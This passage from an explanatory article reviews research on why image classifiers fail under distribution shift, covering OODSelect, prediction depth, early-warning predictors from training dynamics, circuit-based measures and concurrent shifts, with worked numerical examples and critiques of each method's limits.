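| Terra Incognita, new site | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all images and −0.60 in the subgroup. It stayed strongly positive for randomly chosen images and was near zero for the images that most networks got wrong, so OODSelect had not simply collected difficult images. The conclusion also held when the networks used for selection and for checking had different architectures, although the strength of the effect changed.

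In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, MIT's own account of the work, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. The percentages match the rounded subgroup sizes in the paper, but her claim is stronger than the results support. A correlation of −0.3 means only that networks with higher source accuracy tended to do somewhat worse on the subgroup.

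The correlation also doesn't show how much worse the models with higher source accuracy did. Suppose each 10-point rise in source accuracy lowers accuracy by 2 points on 77% of the target images and raises it by 20 points on the rest. Overall target accuracy then rises by about 3 points, but source accuracy is still negatively correlated with accuracy on the larger subgroup, even though the loss there is only 2 points.

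A negative correlation also does not prove that the networks used context. At the new camera-trap site, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded ones included centred bobcats in daylight. Among the X-rays, networks that did better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the lung lining or a widened central chest. Differences in labelling could also produce a negative correlation. If two hospitals apply different rules for the same finding, a network that has learned the source hospital's rule more precisely will make predictions that differ more often from the other hospital's labels.

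OODSelect needs true labels from the target domain, so developers can use it to audit a dataset but not to warn a hospital that has no labelled images of its own. Even when a developer knows the subgroup, a few labelled examples may not be enough. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), models corrected for shortcuts scored much higher on the validation images used to choose between them than on test images. On one version of CelebA, choosing by validation score favoured a correction at the wrong place in the network.

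One reason was that some subgroups had very few validation images. If a subgroup has only two images, a model that guesses at random between two labels has a 25% chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their guesses are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is 99.7%.

### Shortcuts that a network learns early

Training can reveal warning signs without any target images. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) argue that a spurious correlation harms a network only if it is easier for the network to learn than the object. They measured ease by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs to settle on an answer. At each layer, they compared an image's embedding with those of labelled training images and took the most common label among the nearest ones. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which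 this label no longer changes. For example, if the labels across a five-layer network are horse, cow, horse, cow and cow, the depth is 4.

To test the argument, they stacked two small pictures and trained a ResNet to classify the combined image. In training, either half alone was enough to identify the label perfectly, but only the bottom half counted as the object. They then blanked out the top half. The numbers in brackets are average prediction depths for each kind of picture on its own.

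| Top half (shortcut) | Bottom half (object) | Accuracy with both halves | Accuracy with the top blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 100.0% | 50.8% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 100.0% | 50.5% |

The network didn't rely on the shortcut when it was harder than the object, but when the shortcut was easier, blanking it out cut accuracy to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. The blank space itself can't explain the drop, because the networks in the other two rows were given the same blank space and lost almost no accuracy. This is good causal evidence that the network relied on the easier shortcut in these small pictures.

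Easy shortcuts should show up as a cluster of images with low prediction depth. Murali and colleagues added a white patch to images of Japanese characters, in a different position for each of the ten classes. The average prediction depth fell from 5.25 to 1.06, and the network trained on the patched images scored only about 8% on images without patches.

They saw a similar pattern in a 121-layer network trained to detect a collapsed lung. The chest drain used to treat the condition is a possible shortcut, as it is for fluid around the lung. After one pass through the training images, many images already had a depth of 4 or 40, and these clusters hardly changed later. Heat maps of the early layers highlighted drains and other marks. The network's AUC was 0.94 when the patients with collapsed lungs had drains and 0.74 when they didn't. Because the comparison used different patients, some of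 the difference could come from how visible the condition was in each group.

An early cluster can also mean that the task is easy, not that the network is using a shortcut. Ordinary handwritten digits have an average depth of 2.2 because they are easy to recognise, and a brightly coloured fish might be equally easy. The developer has to judge whether the task should be harder than the early cluster suggests. It is reasonable to expect this of a collapsed lung, because radiologists find the condition difficult to detect.

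Watching only the first layers can miss shortcuts that form deeper in a network, such as the CelebA shortcut that Tsoy and Konstantinov studied. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) tested simple classifiers on each layer of a vision transformer and found that the last layer worked well on images close to the training data, but intermediate layers became more useful as the shift grew.

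### Predicting a loss of accuracy before it happens

Prediction depth can reveal a shortcut that a network has already learned, but not when the shortcut will start to reduce accuracy on other domains. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, tried to predict this from measurements on source data alone.

The task was to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Monin added one coloured pixel, whose colour always matched the label, to the upper left corner of every training image. The target images were the same digits without the pixel. In many training runs, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together for some time before separating. Monin defined the start of the loss as the first step at which the two differed by more than 5 percentage points and did so again in at least 81 of the next 90 steps.

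At every step, Monin recorded nine quantities:

- the error and the accuracy on the current batch of training images
- the size of the gradient and the size of the network's weights
- how far the weights had moved since the previous step and since the start
- the network's average confidence, its confidence when right, and the entropy of its predictions

Monin summarised each quantity over the latest 100 steps by its current value, average, standard deviation and slope. A logistic regression used these 36 numbers to estimate the probability that a lasting loss would begin within the next 200 steps. Monin trained this predictor on small convolutional networks and tested it on new runs of the same design, then, without retraining it, on a fully connected network. Half of the test cases came shortly before a loss and half came earlier, so guessing would score 0.50.

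| What the predictor received | New runs, same design | Different design |
|---|---|---|
| All nine quantities, all four summaries | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| All nine quantities, averages only | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Confidence and entropy only | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Weights and gradients only | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Training time only | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training time alone did not predict losses, so the predictor had not just learned when they usually occur. Confidence and entropy predicted losses almost as well on the other design, probably because they have the same meaning in any classifier. The size of the weights and gradients depends on the design, and a predictor based on them did worse than guessing on the new one.

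Recent history mattered most for avoiding false alarms. In runs that never had a lasting loss, the predictor raised an alarm at about 3% of steps with all four summaries, compared with 9–13% with averages alone and 75–82% with current values alone. Even 3% amounts to about 350 alarms over the roughly 11,700 steps that count in a full run of 12,000, so a developer who stopped training at the first alarm might stop many sound runs. The runs of the other design all had a loss, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from them.

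The result is further limited because Monin kept only runs that reached 75% source accuracy and in which the loss began after at least 500 steps of training. This excluded the networks that adopted the shortcut quickly, which a developer would most want to catch. The selection also used accuracy on images without the pixel, so someone with only source data couldn't tell whether the predictor had been tested on runs like theirs.

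The shortcut was also as simple as possible, a single pixel that always predicted the label. If the shortcut were instead a background that matched the label in 90% of images, the exceptions would keep producing errors during training, and the nine quantities could behave differently. The experiment shows that source measurements can give an early warning, but it gives no reason to expect 74% accuracy on a hospital's X-rays.

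### Judging a model by its inner workings

In another approach, researchers examine which internal connections a network uses after training. A circuit is the set of connections that matter most for the network's answers. To find one, researchers estimate how much the output would change if each connection carried its average signal instead of its signal for the current image, then keep the connections with the largest effects.

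*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives two measures from the circuits of vision transformers, and neither needs target labels. Dependency Depth Bias measures how a network's reliance on its connections is distributed over its depth, which helps a developer choose between networks before deployment. The Circuit Shift Score compares one network's circuits on source and new images, to monitor the network after deployment. On average, Dependency Depth Bias improved the correlation with target accuracy by 13.4% over existing measures, and the Circuit Shift Score improved it by 34.1%.

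Peng and colleagues tested how to choose between networks when the artistic style (PACS), hospital (Camelyon) or camera site (Terra Incognita) changes. Source accuracy isn't always a safe guide. In each pair below, taken from the supplement to *Inside-Out*, the networks with higher source accuracy did worse in the target domain. The figures are averages over several training settings.

| Change | Starting point for training | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
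|---|---|---|---|
| Style | ImageNet (large version) | 96.6% | 67.7% |
| Style | CLIP | 92.1% | 69.5% |
| Hospital | Random weights | 93.4% | 68.6% |
| Hospital | Masked autoencoder | 91.2% | 83.6% |
| Site | ImageNet (standard version) | 77.1% | 28.6% |
| Site | CLIP (trained on LAION data) | 75.0% | 33.8% |

The reversal is clearest for the hospitals, where the gap in target accuracy is 15 points. For style, it is small enough to be due to chance. At new camera sites, even the best starting point averaged only 34% accuracy, so choosing the top one from a perfect ranking would still have given poor results.

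In the supplement's results for the 12 changes of style, one version of Dependency Depth Bias accounted for 86% of the variation in target accuracy on average, against 77% for source accuracy, and it did better in 11 of the 12 cases. But a developer choosing a network mainly needs to rank the candidates correctly, and Dependency Depth Bias was only slightly better for that. Its average rank correlation with target accuracy was 0.90, against 0.88 for source accuracy. Another version of the measure accounted for only 68% of the variation.

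The Circuit Shift Score can use several measures of distance. One of them counts how many important connections two circuits share:

distance = 1 − connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

If 60 of a network's 100 most important connections on source images are also among its 100 most important on new images, the distance is 1 − 60/140 = 0.57. A large distance shows that the network is processing the new images differently, but not that it has switched to the background or that its answers are wrong. The distance also depends on how well the extraction method identifies the circuit. Peng and colleagues compared several methods on Waterbirds, and the mismatch between the circuit and the full network ranged from 0.05 to 0.59, compared with 0.75 for connections picked at random.

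Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, extract a separate circuit for each class and compare the circuits across domains:

alignment = average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes

Suppose the cow circuits in two domains have a similarity of 0.8 and the horse circuits 0.7, while the similarities between cow and horse circuits are 0.3 and 0.2. The alignment is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. It falls if the network recognises cows differently in the new domain, or if it starts to process cows and horses alike.

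Across 48 networks on PACS, alignment had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy in domains left out of training, compared with 0.58 for a common method that compares embeddings. Source accuracy is a more demanding baseline. Its correlation also averaged 0.88 in the style tests by Peng and colleagues, although those tests used different networks and training domains.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the ranking by alignment becomes reliable as the number of sampled domains M grows. The chance of putting two networks in the wrong order is at most

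(variance of the difference in alignment) / (M × average difference²)

If the difference averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the limit is 4/M. With 40 domains this is 10%, but with three it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The proof concerns the order of the alignment scores. The paper assumes that a more accurate network always has the higher score, and supports this assumption with experiments. A circuit depends on the images that pass through the network, so comparing domains requires images from more than one, although the paper describes the method as using only the network's weights.

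None of these circuit measures shows whether context is the cause of a problem. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) comes closer by ranking vision-language models according to which cues they rely on and how much those cues are expected to change. As in Li's model, reliance on context does harm only when the context changes enough. The reliance measure ranked the models usefully when the estimated shift was above about 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale, but source error could be the better guide for smaller shifts. Overestimating every kind of shift by 0.10 doubled the average loss from choosing the wrong model, so the ranking needs a fairly accurate forecast of the target domain.

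### Several shifts at once

A new hospital or camera site usually changes several things together. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, created such combinations deliberately. They evaluated 26 methods on 168 pairs of source and target data from eight datasets, with more than 100,000 models in all. In pictures of coloured shapes, for example, they could introduce three kinds of shift:

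- **Spurious correlation:** colour matches shape in 99% of training images.
- **Rare values:** very few training images are red.
- **Unseen values:** no training image is blue.

They could also combine these, for instance by linking shape to the object's colour and leaving out one background colour. In the target images, every combination of shape, colour and size was equally common.

Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but spurious correlation alone lowered accuracy more than rare and unseen values did together. Adding either of those to spurious correlation caused almost no further loss, probably because a model that already relies on colour has little accuracy left to lose when the background also changes. A developer therefore can't estimate the effect of a new site by adding up the losses from separate tests.

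The ranking depends partly on how strong each shift was. A link that holds in 99% of images is extreme, and a weaker one might have done less damage than a large set of unseen values. The researchers also compared the shifts mainly on two datasets, because the others had too few images to keep the training sets the same size.

Methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others. Pretraining gave the most reliable gain. It raised a small ResNet's average accuracy from 62.4% to 81.5% on the five controlled datasets and from 53.9% to 61.6% on three real-world datasets of camera-trap, satellite and tissue-slide images. Jeon and colleagues also recommend standard image augmentation, such as random changes of colour and shape, but on the real-world data it helped only the pretrained network. The four types of augmentation raised that network's accuracy to between 66.5% and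 70.3%, but lowered the accuracy of the network trained from scratch to between 48.8% and 52.2%.

Accuracy on the controlled datasets also predicted accuracy on the real ones poorly. Without further training, seven vision-language models, all from 2024 or earlier, averaged 82.3% accuracy on the controlled datasets and 32.2% on the camera-trap, satellite and tissue images. Part of that gap comes from harder tasks and specialist subjects rather than distribution shifts. Even on the simple shapes, rewording the question raised one model's accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%.
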